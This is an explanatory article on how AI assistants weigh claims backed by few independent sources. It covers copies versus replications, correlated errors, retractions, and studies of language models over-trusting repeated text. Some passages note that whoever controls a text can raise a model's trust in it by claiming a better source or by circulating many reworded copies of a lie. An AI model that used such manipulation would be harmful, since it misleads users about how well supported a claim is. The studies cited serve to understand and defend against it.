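# How an AI assistant should treat claims that rest on a few unreplicated sources

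## What it means for a claim to rest on thin evidence

A claim rests on thin evidence when it comes from very few independent sources and nobody has replicated or corroborated any of them. Nobody yet knows whether most such claims are true, though a fair number are. Many of the questions people ask AI assistants involve thin evidence, such as questions about a supplement that one team has tried, a rare disease with a handful of case reports, or a local official whom a single newspaper profiled. An AI assistant here means a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of documents. Many assistants can also search the web or read files that a user supplies.

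### One trial, five documents

Suppose a research team randomly assigns 60 adults with migraine to a supplement or a placebo. The supplement group has 2 fewer migraine days a month than the placebo group, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 3.8. The interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, so the benefit could be anywhere from one day every five months to nearly four days a month. The team posts a preprint (a manuscript not yet peer reviewed), a journal publishes the article, the university's press office sends out a release, and two news sites run stories. No other team has tested the supplement.

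A user asks an assistant whether a supplement helps with migraine. A web search returns five pages that agree, but all five rely on the same trial. If a pharmacist mixed up the bottles during that trial, all five pages are wrong, and their agreement does not make that error less likely.

A *document* is any text that contains the claim, such as a paper, preprint, news story, web page or database entry. An *independent source* is a separate origin of evidence, such as a study, an eyewitness's observation or an original record, and it counts once however many documents repeat it. A *copy* is a document that repeats an earlier one, word for word or reworded, without adding new evidence. The migraine claim has five documents and one independent source. The journal article counts as a copy of the preprint because peer reviewers may have caught mistakes in it, but they didn't collect new data.

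*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026), a study of how language models handle duplicated news, makes nearly the same distinctions. It points out that journalists' two-source rule has always applied to sources, not publications. It also separates some properties that are easily confused. Two texts can resemble each other without one deriving from the other, and two outlets that gathered their information separately can both be wrong. Outlets can also agree to spread the same falsehood without copying each other's text, which makes them look independent when they are not.

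A *replication*, which tests the same question again with new data, would strengthen the evidence. Here that means a second trial with other patients. A *reproduction* is less demanding because it re-runs the same analysis on the same data. For instance, a statistician could obtain the 60 patients' headache diaries and check that she also gets 2 days. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, a press release about a study of 600 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, distinguishes both from robustness, which means that the same data give the same result under a different analysis. Where the study's analysts could attempt a reproduction, they got at least approximately the same results for about 74% of papers and exactly the same results for 54%. Neither a match nor a mismatch settles whether a finding is true. A match shows that the original team reported its analysis accurately,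 while a mismatch can come from poor documentation or the checker's own mistake.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. When a calibrated assistant gives claims 70%, about 70% of them turn out to be true. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, so a single wrong answer at 70% doesn't show whether an assistant is calibrated. In *Decision Under Conflict*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1992) paired calibration with resolution, the ability to distinguish events that happen from events that do not. Resolution matters because an assistant can be calibrated without being useful. If half of some class of findings hold up, an assistant that answers "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which findings will hold up.

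### A probability and the evidence behind it

Even a well-calibrated probability leaves something out. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, illustrate the gap with a coin of unknown bias. One observer has seen it land heads once in two tosses. Another has seen 20 heads in 40. Suppose that before the first toss each of them regarded every possible bias as equally likely. The probability of heads on the next toss then follows a formula that goes by the name of Laplace's rule:

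p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

where k is the number of heads and n the number of tosses so far. Both observers arrive at 50%. They part company as soon as the coin lands again.

| Seen so far | Probability of heads | After one more head | After 8 heads in 10 more tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 2 tosses | 2/4 = 50% | 3/5 = 60% | 10/14 ≈ 71% |
| 20 heads in 40 tosses | 21/42 = 50% | 22/43 ≈ 51% | 29/52 ≈ 56% |

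The two beliefs differ in how much evidence supports the probability, and so in how far new evidence should move it. Li and colleagues measure this amount of evidence in observations. For an ideal reasoner, the first belief is worth two tosses and the second forty, though the language models they tested often fell well short of this ideal.

The same arithmetic shows what happens when a reader counts copies as independent evidence. Suppose somebody tosses the coin once, gets heads, and five people report it. An observer who knows that all five are describing one toss should put the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, or 67%. An observer who thinks they are describing five separate tosses will put it at 6/7, or 86%. The second observer overestimates both the probability and the amount of evidence behind it, and so will adjust too little if later tosses come up tails.

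The number of patients in a trial doesn't by itself show how strong the evidence is, since a flaw in how the team measured headaches would still be there with 6,000 participants. But the amount of evidence behind a belief does affect how much a new result should change it. Suppose a second migraine trial, larger and well run, finds that a supplement has no effect. Someone who believed in the supplement because of one trial of 60 people should become much less confident, while someone who had thirty sound trials should hardly change their mind. A user who hears only that the supplement "probably works" can't tell which position they are in, or whether it would be sensible to wait for more research.

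In a chapter first published in 1921 and included in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*, the economist Keynes called the amount of evidence for an argument its "weight". He argued that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but always adds weight. One of his examples uses two urns of black and white balls. The first is known to hold equal numbers of each, while the second holds them in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing white is one half in both cases, but it has more weight behind it in the first. Keynes thought the weights of two arguments could be compared only in a restricted class of cases, and he was unsure whether the idea had much practical use. He was particularly troubled that he could find no principle for when to stop gathering evidence and act. An AI assistant faces the same problem because it can always run another search.

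In *The weighing of evidence and the determinants of confidence*, Griffin and Tversky (1992) proposed that people's confidence follows the strength of evidence (how extreme or striking it is) and takes too little account of its weight (how plentiful or credible it is). In the standard example, readers of a letter of recommendation respond to how warm it is and neglect how credible the writer is. As a result, people are overconfident when evidence is striking but scant, and underconfident when it is plentiful but undramatic.

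Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Three heads in three tosses give a 77% probability that the coin favours heads. Ten heads in seventeen tosses give the same probability, because only the surplus of heads over tails matters here, and it is three in both cases. Yet three out of three looks far more convincing. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, reports that in experiments with similar samples, people overestimated the probability when the sample was small and the proportion extreme, and underestimated it when the sample was large and the proportion moderate. The pattern also appeared outside games of chance. People were clearly overconfident when predicting how a near-stranger would play a simple game of cooperation, and slightly underconfident when predicting their own play.

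Tversky applied the same account to science: when people judge how likely an experiment is to replicate, they give a lot of weight to the size of the effect and too little to the size of the sample. In the migraine case, the effect is "two fewer days a month", which would be in the headline, and the amount of evidence is "60 people, once". The psychology also calls for some caution, because the replication atlas kept by FORRT, an open-science group, lists just one replication of Griffin and Tversky, by Antoniou and colleagues in 2015, with a mixed outcome. In that study, accounting for participants' risk aversion changed the conclusions about how far they departed from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

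### Documents and training memory

An assistant can draw evidence from documents in front of it or from its training memory. It can count the documents that a user has pasted in or a search has returned, compare their dates and bylines, and notice when two news stories quote the same press release. Training memory is what the model absorbed from its training text and now holds only as numerical parameters. This memory has no visible record of how many documents a claim appeared in or where those documents got it.

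How often an answer appears in a model's training text affects how well the model recalls it. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) studied nanochat, a family of small language models whose training text is public, and counted the training documents that contained the answer to each of several thousand questions. Models of about two billion parameters, answering from memory, were more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in 51 or more documents as when it appeared in one to five. Frequency mattered less when the model was given a passage containing the answer. Assistants in current use are much larger, so the size of the effect may not carry over to them.

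However, these document counts don't account for copying. A model could well memorize a press release reprinted on sixty websites more firmly than a careful trial published in one journal. For most models, outsiders can't even make the count, because they don't know what the training data are or can't access them.

An assistant can be asked where an answer came from, but its reply may not show how many sources support the answer. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) gave four models a one-sentence document and a factual question, let each model answer, and then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Swapping the document after the answer never changed the reply. Transplanting the internal state that the model had stored while processing the question and answer did change it, in every case that met the experiment's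 entry conditions. The reply therefore depends on a trace left over from answering, and is more than a guess made afterwards from the document on the page. The experiments do not establish that such replies are accurate in general, and a reply of "from my own knowledge" does not show whether that knowledge came from one training document or ten thousand.

When a claim rests on thin evidence, an assistant has a strong reason to look for documents before answering. If it recalls "two fewer migraine days" from training, it can't tell from memory alone that the figure comes from a single trial, but it can find out by reading the five pages.

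### Two opposite errors

An assistant can mislead a user by repeating a thinly supported claim as fact. If it says "This supplement reduces migraine by two days a month," it reports the trial's figure correctly, but the user comes away believing something much firmer than the trial supports. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), which tested language models for hallucination and overconfidence, 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge. At the extreme, an assistant may confidently describe something that does not exist, such as the invented disease bixonimania.

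The opposite error is to hedge every claim alike. "Some research suggests it may help, but results vary and more studies are needed" is equally safe to write about the migraine supplement and about a drug tested in thirty trials, so a reader learns almost nothing from it. The hedges in *Wrong with Confidence* were somewhat informative, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. But the degree of hedging scored only 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A weaker statement is also not automatically more accurate. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) points out that a qualification can correct an overclaim or preserve a genuine limitation, but it can also introduce a doubt that the source never raised.

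A blanket instruction to be more cautious trades the first error for the second. To avoid both, an assistant has to find out how thin the evidence is before it settles on any wording. The order of the work matters, since a retraction of the migraine trial, say, would leave nothing for the later steps to estimate:

1. Count the independent sources behind the documents.
2. Check whether a publisher has retracted or corrected any of them.
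3. Estimate how likely a single finding of this kind is to hold up.
4. Where a few studies exist, grade them as a body of evidence.
5. Where the question concerns a little-documented disease, person or event, judge whether it exists at all.
6. Decide whether to answer, look further or abstain, which means saying that one does not know or that the evidence does not settle the matter.
7. Word the answer so that the reader learns both how likely the claim is and how much evidence stands behind it.
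8. Test whether the assistant did all this well, and train it where it did not. This last job falls to developers and outside evaluators.

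## Counting the independent sources

To count the independent sources behind a claim, an assistant identifies where each document's support for the claim comes from, groups the documents that share an origin, and counts the groups. The five migraine documents all go back to the same trial, so they count as one source.

The number of independent sources depends on the claim. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, point out that two articles can rely on the same measurement for one claim but provide separate evidence for another. If one of the news reporters also phoned three pharmacies to ask what the supplement costs, her story would be an independent source on the price, but it would still add nothing to the evidence that the supplement prevents migraine.

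Search assistants often cite copies of one source as if they were independent sources. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, all of which had passed an automated check of the final answer. Of these, 33.2% cited several pages that traced back to a single origin. A reader who saw those citations would have thought the support broader than it was.

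### Tracing documents to their origin

In news, copying is routine. Metales and colleagues ran copy-detection software over 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019, and it linked 18.9% of them to nearly identical text at another outlet. The real share is probably higher, because their sample held only about 28% of the collection and so left out many of the matching articles. With help from an AI assistant, they then sorted 150 of the linked pairs by the reason for the match:

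| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both outlets ran the same news-agency story | 52 |
| Both outlets had the same owner, which shares content between its titles | 40 |
| Both outlets licensed the same column, broadcast or other content | 22 |
| Both outlets reproduced the same press release or statement | 8 |
| One outlet republished the other's article | 1 |
| The software made a mistake, usually over a login page or other standard text | 27 |

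Shared ownership is easy to miss, because two newspapers owned by one group can have different names and serve different towns. Press releases probably matter more than this table suggests, since the software finds only near-identical text and reporters often rewrite a release. Metales and colleagues cite Lewis and colleagues' 2008 study of British national newspapers, in which most articles relied wholly or mainly on news agency copy or public-relations material. Journalists' two-source rule guards against this only if the reporter finds out where the second story came from.

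In medicine, one trial can produce several papers. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, give a real example from migraine research. One paper reports STRIVE, a trial that compared the drug erenumab with a placebo. A second, published later in another journal, further analyzes STRIVE's patients. A third reports ARISE, a separate trial of the same drug. The three papers therefore cover only two trials. The clearest sign that papers share a trial is the registration number, which a public register assigns to each trial. Both STRIVE papers are linked to NCT02456740, while ARISE has NCT02483585.

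A paper that gives no registration number could belong to either trial or to neither. An assistant then has to compare details such as where and when the trial ran, how many people took part and what dose they took. Krishna and colleagues note that the Cochrane Handbook, the standard manual for reviews of medical evidence, tells reviewers to link all the reports of one study and keep the useful information from each. The later STRIVE paper, for example, may answer a question that the original left open, even though it doesn't add a second trial.

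Comparing the wording of two documents catches only some copies. Metales and colleagues took 200 news articles and edited them the way client newspapers edit agency stories, by cutting the credit, the first line and the last third. Their software linked 92% of these reprints to the originals. When they had three language models reword the same articles, the software linked none of the results.

A more useful sign is whether the later article contains anything new. An independent report usually adds another witness, figure or place, while a machine rewrite mostly keeps the original names and numbers. A test that measured how many of an article's names, figures and quotations were new caught 91% of one model's rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent pairs. But it caught just 17% of the pairs in which journalists at two outlets had worked from the same source, because journalists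 tend to add their own details when they rework a press release. If the second news story about the supplement quotes a local neurologist and gives national migraine figures, it will look independent even though its only evidence about the supplement is the 60-person trial.

A message's stated source can be wrong too. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that a claimed source changes how much weight models give a message even when nothing authenticates the claim. Anyone who controls the text can therefore get it more weight by claiming a better source.

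### What agreement is worth

Suppose a claim starts out at 50%, and each report is right 65% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. A report in favour is then 0.65 / 0.35 ≈ 1.86 times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. This ratio is the report's *Bayes factor*. To update on several independent reports, one multiplies the starting odds by each Bayes factor in turn. The starting odds here are 1 to 1, so three independent reports in favour give

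1.86 × 1.86 × 1.86 ≈ 6.4

or odds of 6.4 to 1, which is a probability of 86.5%. If two of the three reports are copies of the other, only one factor of 1.86 applies and the probability is 65%. Someone who took the five migraine documents for independent reports of this quality would arrive at 96%, when the right answer is still 65%. (The 65% is an illustration, and says nothing about how often trials like this one hold up.)

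Two agreeing reports can look the same whether one copies the other or they are independent. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) proves that no rule can always be right if it uses only what the reports say and how reliable each one is. If each report is 65% reliable, the correct probability is 65% when one copies the other and 77.5% when they are independent, so any single answer is off by at least 6 percentage points in one of the two cases. An assistant needs information about where the reports came from, such as bylines, agency credits, dates or registration numbers. If it can't find any, it should count two agreeing reports as "one or two" independent sources.

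### Reports that share some of their errors

Many reports are only partly independent. Several statisticians might each estimate the supplement's effect from the same 60 headache diaries, some of which are hard to read. Their estimates would all share an error, because these 60 people may not be typical and may have kept their diaries badly. Each estimate would also have its own error, from misreading some of the entries. Averaging the estimates would reduce the misreading errors but not the shared error.

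Let v be the variance of the error in one estimate, and r the fraction of that variance that all the estimates share. If the reading errors are unrelated, r is also the correlation between the errors of any two estimates. The average of k estimates has an error variance of

v × [r + (1 − r)/k] = v × [1 + (k − 1)r] / k

whereas the average of n independent estimates has a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal shows how many independent estimates the k dependent ones are worth:

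n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) credits this result to a 1985 paper by the decision analysts Clemen and Winkler. Bara also derives it, and notes that survey statisticians have long used the same correction for samples whose members resemble one another. Five reports with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.5 independent ones (5 / 3.4).

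| Number of reports | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 1 (copies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Most that any number can be worth | no limit | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1 |

The last row is 1/r. At a correlation of 0.6, a thousand reports are worth less than two independent ones.

The formula is exact when errors follow a normal distribution and every pair of reports has the same correlation. Yes-or-no reports behave slightly differently. Shao and colleagues worked out the values for reports that are right 65% of the time. At a correlation of 0.3, a second agreeing report from the same source adds 0.53 of an independent report, and a third adds 0.18. Three such reports raise the probability from 50% to 74%, compared with 65% if they were copies and 86.5% if they were independent. At a correlation of 0.6, the additions fall to 0.24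 and 0.03, and the probability reaches only 69%.

A partly dependent report adds some evidence because it could have reached a different result. If the first statistician had misread a page of diaries, the second might well have got a different figure, so her agreement makes that mistake less likely. A news story that copies the press release would repeat the figure even if it were wrong.

Sources with separate origins can still have related errors. A second trial by the migraine team would count as a second independent source, but both trials might use the same badly designed diary. Their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between two teams that had never worked together, though nobody could say exactly how correlated their errors were.

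Bara also measured the effect of ignoring shared errors. A small language model read memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's revenue, and Bara combined the estimates into a 95% interval as though they were independent. With one reading of one memo, the interval contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time. With 32 readings of the same memo, the figure fell to 26.3%, because the interval had shrunk far more than the evidence justified. With 16 readings, each of a different memo, the interval contained the true revenue 92.7% of the time.

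The model also tended to repeat its own reading mistakes, with a correlation of about 0.72 between one reading and the next. So if an assistant gives a question to five copies of the same model, and all five read the migraine trial and agree, their agreement barely adds to what one copy found.

### How language models respond to repetition

Metales and colleagues tested whether models treat reprints as confirmation. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so that no model could have learned the answers in training, and attributed the reports to invented news outlets. Each model had to label a claim true or false given one report, three identical reports from different outlets, or three reports in different words. Another version added a note that the three identical reports were reprints of one agency story and counted as one source.

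| Share of false claims accepted | 1 report | 3 identical reports | 3 identical reports with the note | 3 differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Three reprints of a report raised phi4's acceptance from 0.21 to 0.90, and a note identifying them as copies did not significantly change this. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything after a single report, so copies could raise its acceptance only slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to follow the note consistently, but it overcorrected, rejecting every claim, including true ones about invented people. Three known copies should count as much as one report, and Pro had accepted 64% of the false claims after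 one report.

Some of that overreaction comes from the forced choice. When the researchers also allowed "unsure", Gemini 2.5 Pro gave that answer for 89% of the claims with one report, 41% with three copies, and 100% with three copies and the note. In this version of the test, the model with the note was unsure about as often as it was with a single report, as it would be if it counted the sources well.

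When a claim appears more than once, much of its added influence on a model seems to come from the repeated text itself. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products. One version of each fact was attributed to a government agency and the other to a social media user, and the models generally favoured the government's version. All 13 switched to the social media version when it appeared twice under the same user's name, but they still favoured the government's when the social media version appeared once under two users' names. On average, adding a named source shifted the models' preferences by about 6 points, while repeating a table from the same source shifted them by about 30. A careful reader would have given some weight to the extra user and none to the repetition.

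Ten reworded versions of one argument can sway a model more than passages from ten separate web pages. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduces GroupQA, a set of 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions with 15,058 passages from the web. On a sample of 200 questions, four models saw up to ten passages that contradicted their initial answer. The passages either came from different web pages or were paraphrases of a single passage. Paraphrases changed the answer more often in all four models, with rates of 76.5% against 67.6% for DeepSeek-R1-8B and 69.8% against 62.9% for Llama 3.1 70B. For Llama, different pages changed the answer more often when there were only one or two passages, but paraphrases did so as the number grew. Different web pages may share an origin, so this doesn't compare copies with truly independent evidence.

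These experiments mostly used small or older models, and newer ones don't all behave alike. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on invented scenarios in which sources disagreed, changing one feature at a time. Whether the reports had separate origins shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55.0, but those of the later GPT-6 Sol by only 0.7. GPT-6 Sol did switch sides every time the researchers swapped the sources' past records of accuracy. The scenarios had no single correct answer, so a small shift isn't necessarily a mistake, but a developer can't assume that a newer model gives more weight to independence.

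Zhang and colleagues also found that a model can identify a relevant fact without using it. Qwen3.8-27B named the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, but swapping the records did not change which source it agreed with.

Krishna and colleagues found a similar gap with real medical papers. For each of three drug claims, including the one about erenumab and migraine, they gave GPT-5.5 the original trial report and two later papers, and asked which paper came from an independent trial. It was right in all 10 calls for each claim. In separate calls, they gave it the original report and the later paper from the same trial, and asked it to judge the evidence as a whole. It marked the later paper as independent corroboration in all five calls for each claim. It did not make this mistake with exact repeats.

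The calls for each claim repeated the same input, so they amount to three cases, not fifteen. Those three still show that an assistant can correctly judge whether sources report the same trial and then miscount the independent sources. An assistant should group the sources by trial and use those groups explicitly when it weighs the claim.

### Should an assistant count each source once?

The obvious remedy is to tell the model which papers share a source before it judges the claim. In two further medical cases, Krishna and colleagues gave the models trial identifiers and told them to combine evidence by trial. GPT-5.5 had previously credited the second paper wrongly in 4 out of 5 calls in each case. With the identifiers and instruction, it never did, and it still credited the independent trial every time. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, made the mistake in every call despite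 the instruction.

Schuster and colleagues likewise found that telling models to ignore repetition helped but often wasn't enough. When they retrained Gemma-3-4B and prompted it to consider credibility, the effect of repetition fell by up to 79.2%.

The software that prepares documents for a model can also do the grouping. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of grouping by keeping the same 160 words in the same order and changing only the number of records they filled. Splitting text from one source into four records raised the probability that four small models gave to the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four sources into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points. Many search tools cut long pages into chunks, so they may unintentionally present one source as several.

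Liu and colleagues recommend removing repeats within a group but keeping passages that add information. If the migraine article reports side effects that the preprint left out, the two belong in the same group and both should stay in the model's input.

Grouping works less well as an automatic threshold. Metales and colleagues simulated a model that learns from a stream of news, in which half the true claims had one original source and each lie had one origin and ten copies. A two-source rule, which accepted any claim that appeared to have two origins, accepted 57% of the lies. The rule relied on a detector that caught 92% of copies, and each copy it missed looked like a new source. The chance of missing at least one of ten copies is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. This chance rises with the number of copies, so a liar gains by sending out more. The rule also rejected the half of the true claims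 that had only one source.

Showing a language model one report from each group and letting it judge the claim worked better. This reduced the share of copied lies that four models accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and reduced the share of truths they accepted by at most 4.2 points on average. With this detector, though, the method did not help against reworded copies.

Even when reports are grouped correctly by source, counting each source only once can throw away evidence. Shao and colleagues tested this with problems that had an exact answer. Two sources each issued three reports, each report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt stated how strongly errors were correlated among reports from the same source. The models gave a probability first with no special instruction, then after the researchers told them to use only the earliest report from each source.

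Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but one or two of 2,976 problems. With it, they followed the rule faithfully and did worse wherever the reports contained some independent information. The measure was the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The loss was greatest when reports from the same source had unrelated errors, which made the shared label irrelevant. In that case, the instruction worsened the expected score by 0.044, from about 0.133 to 0.177, because the models used two reports instead of six. When the reports were full copies, the instruction did not worsen the score.

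Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to give too much weight to agreeing reports from one source. The instruction improved its score by 0.030 when the reports were copies and worsened it by about the same amount when their errors were unrelated. Whether the instruction helps depends on whether the reports' errors are related and on how the model weighed the reports without it.

Shao and colleagues also tried a more exact note, which told the models that a copy or rewording adds no information, and that the information added by separate reports from one source depends on how those reports arose. The note almost never did harm. Its worst average loss across four models and four levels of correlation was 0.0002. But with copies, it improved Haiku's score by only 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the blunt rule.

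No web page comes with a figure for how its errors correlate with another page's. In a smaller test, Shao and colleagues replaced the exact correlation with a rough verbal description and withheld some other details. Claude Opus 5.5 then came within 0.001 of the full-information answer in 319 of 998 problems, compared with all of them before the change. An assistant on the web has a harder task still, because it must judge the dependence itself. It can safely count several documents as one source when it has traced them to the same data and they add nothing further, as with the five about the migraine supplement. But if two reporters at one newspaper have each interviewed a different witness, working for the same paper is a poor reason to ignore one of them.

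## Checking whether a source has been retracted or corrected

Once an assistant has traced a claim to its independent sources, it should check whether a publisher has retracted or corrected any of them. A *retraction* is a publisher's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper's findings.

Checking for retractions matters most when a claim rests on few sources. If 50 equally precise trials tested a supplement, and one found a benefit of 2 days a month while the other 49 each found half a day, the average would be 0.53 days. Retracting the outlier would lower it to 0.50. With only two trials, one at 2 days and one at half a day, the same retraction would lower the average from 1.25 days to 0.5. Retracting the migraine trial could leave no evidence at all, even though all five documents might still be online.

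The *Lancet* has retracted a case report about codeine use and breastfeeding some 20 years after publishing it, according to *Weekend reads* (2026), a weekly digest from Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions. A case report describes one patient or a handful, and anyone who relied on this one alone now has no evidence for the claim.

### The Retraction Watch Database

Retraction Watch's staff also keep a database of retractions, which held over 68,000 by November 2026, according to the site. Crossref, an organization that registers *DOIs* (permanent identifiers for publications), bought the database in September 2023 and made it free to use. Users can download it or query it with software, and staff update it every working day, according to Crossref's *Retraction Watch* page.

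Each entry lists the paper's title, authors, journal and publication date, the date of the notice, and any DOIs for the paper and the notice. It also gives the type of notice (retraction, correction, expression of concern or reinstatement) and one or more reasons for it from a standard list.

Publishers can report retractions to Crossref, but many have not. When Crossref bought the Retraction Watch database, publishers had reported about 14,000 retractions to it, while Retraction Watch had collected 43,000. Together the two sources covered around 50,000, so a tool that used only the publishers' reports would have missed more than two thirds of them.

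The combined data still have gaps. RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report* describes a rival database with more than 130,000 records since 2000, compiled from Crossref, PubMed, Google Scholar and others. That total includes withdrawn publications, so the difference in size doesn't show how many retractions Retraction Watch has missed. Crossref warns that the Retraction Watch database covers corrections and expressions of concern less fully than retractions. The database is also limited to scholarly work, so if a claim rests on a newspaper's profile of a local official, the assistant has to look for a correction on the newspaper's site.

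Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, analyzed 46,087 of the database's retractions. Problems with results or conclusions were among the reasons for 39.2% of them, plagiarism for 30.8%, concerns about data for 25.5% and concerns about peer review for 22.7%. The figures overlap because most entries list several reasons. They are also heavily influenced by one publisher, Hindawi, which accounts for a quarter of the retractions after withdrawing thousands of papers in 2022 and 2023.

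Retractions are often slow. The median time from publication to retraction was 41 days at IEEE, an engineering society, but about a year and a half at Elsevier and 4.3 years at PLOS. In 2026, Retraction Watch reported that a BMJ Group journal had retracted a paper on stents nine years after a journalist raised concerns about it. If the migraine trial came out last year, there may not have been time for anyone to find a serious problem and persuade the journal to act.

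### Looking up a paper

For each independent source that is a scholarly paper, an assistant can check the record in five steps.

1. **Identify the exact paper and version.** The migraine preprint and the journal article have separate DOIs, and a notice attached to one may not appear on the other. The assistant should check both.
2. **Look up the DOI.** If there isn't one, the assistant can search by PubMed number or title. A title pasted into the search page may fail because of hidden characters around hyphens and brackets, so the user guide from Retraction Watch suggests deleting everything from the first such character onwards and choosing from the matches.
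3. **Read the notice and the reason for it.** A "retracted" label can itself be a mistake. In November 2025, a user of Crossref's forum queried whether 18 Elsevier articles carried the label wrongly. Journals also sometimes reverse a retraction, and Oppenlaender counted 98 such reinstatements.
4. **Treat corrections and expressions of concern separately from retractions.** Neither removes the paper from the evidence, though either may change how much it is worth.
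5. **Check which other sources depend on the paper.** If they used its data, they may have to go as well.

Notices vary in how much information they give. Of IEEE's 10,094 retractions, 9,526 are tagged as having notices with little or no information. The database can help because its staff also look at universities' misconduct findings and sometimes at press reports, according to Retraction Watch's *Building The Database* (2023).

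A *correction* fixes an error while leaving the paper in place, so the assistant should use the corrected figures. Some corrections are trivial, such as a misspelled name. But if the migraine team replaced its interval of 0.2 to 3.8 days with one of −0.3 to 3.3 days, the result would be compatible with no benefit, and the headline figure of "two fewer days" would also be out of date.

An *expression of concern* warns readers about a possible problem, often while an investigation is still under way. The assistant should still count the paper as a source, but lower its confidence and tell the user about the warning. These notices make up 27.3% of the database's entries for SAGE and 0.2% of those for Hindawi, so the absence of one is more informative at some publishers than at others.

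A retraction also affects documents that repeat or reuse the paper. News stories usually stay online, and their readers may never hear about the retraction. Retraction Watch reported in 2026 that Russian news outlets had hailed a cancer breakthrough and that the paper's later retraction went unnoticed. If a journal retracted the migraine trial over invented data, the press release and both news stories would lose their support. A later paper that analyzed the same patients would also lose its support, even if nobody had retracted it.

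A review that combined a retracted trial with others would need to be recalculated without it, but a paper that only mentioned the trial in its introduction could be unaffected. A paper can also be retracted after citing a bad source, as happened to one that cited the invented disease bixonimania.

### What the reason means for the claim

A retraction does not always remove the evidence for a claim. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) list five common causes of retraction: plagiarism, duplicate publication, ethical violations, misconduct and mistakes. They point out that misconduct (such as fraud) and mistakes can leave findings without support, while the other three need not invalidate them.

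Applied to the migraine trial, different reasons would have these effects:

| Reason for the retraction | Independent sources left | What the assistant can still use |
|---|---|---|
| The team made up the patients' data | 0 | Nothing from the trial |
| The team found that it had mixed up the bottles | 0 | Nothing, unless the team has repeated the trial |
| The team copied its introduction from another paper | 1 | The result, with a mention of the retraction |
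| The team copied the whole trial report from another team | 1 | The original team's paper |
| The team published the same trial twice | 1 | The version that still stands |

Suppose the supplement had a 20% chance of working before the trial, and the trial's result has a Bayes factor of 4. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, or a 50% probability. If the data turn out to be fabricated, the Bayes factor becomes 1 and the probability returns to 20%. It doesn't fall to zero, because fabricated data are not evidence that the supplement fails.

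If the team only copied its introduction, the probability stays near 50%, though it might drop a little because people who copy text may have taken other shortcuts. If the team published the same trial twice and the assistant mistook the two papers for separate trials, it would have applied the factor of 4 twice and reached 80%. The retraction would then bring the probability back to the correct 50%.

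Most entries list several reasons, and an assistant should read all of them before it treats a retraction as harmless, because a paper with copied text may also have unreliable data. A trial that ran without proper consent, however, might have produced accurate results, and Thelwall and colleagues suggest that whether a model should report such findings is a policy choice for its designers.

Honest mistakes can lead to better evidence. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025) mentions researchers who discovered that a fungus had contaminated their experiments, retracted the paper and redid the study. Journals also sometimes retract a paper and publish a corrected version. An assistant should therefore check whether a retracted paper has a replacement. A few Retraction Watch entries have nothing to do with errors, including a category for guidelines and reviews that journals withdraw because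 they are out of date.

### When there is no notice

The absence of a retraction notice doesn't show that a paper is sound. Journals retract few papers, and how many they retract depends partly on how hard they look for problems. Oppenlaender found retraction rates from 4 per 10,000 publications at Elsevier to 320 at Hindawi. Hindawi's rate rose after its new owner, Wiley, investigated, which suggests that many of the retracted papers had previously carried no notice only because nobody had checked them.

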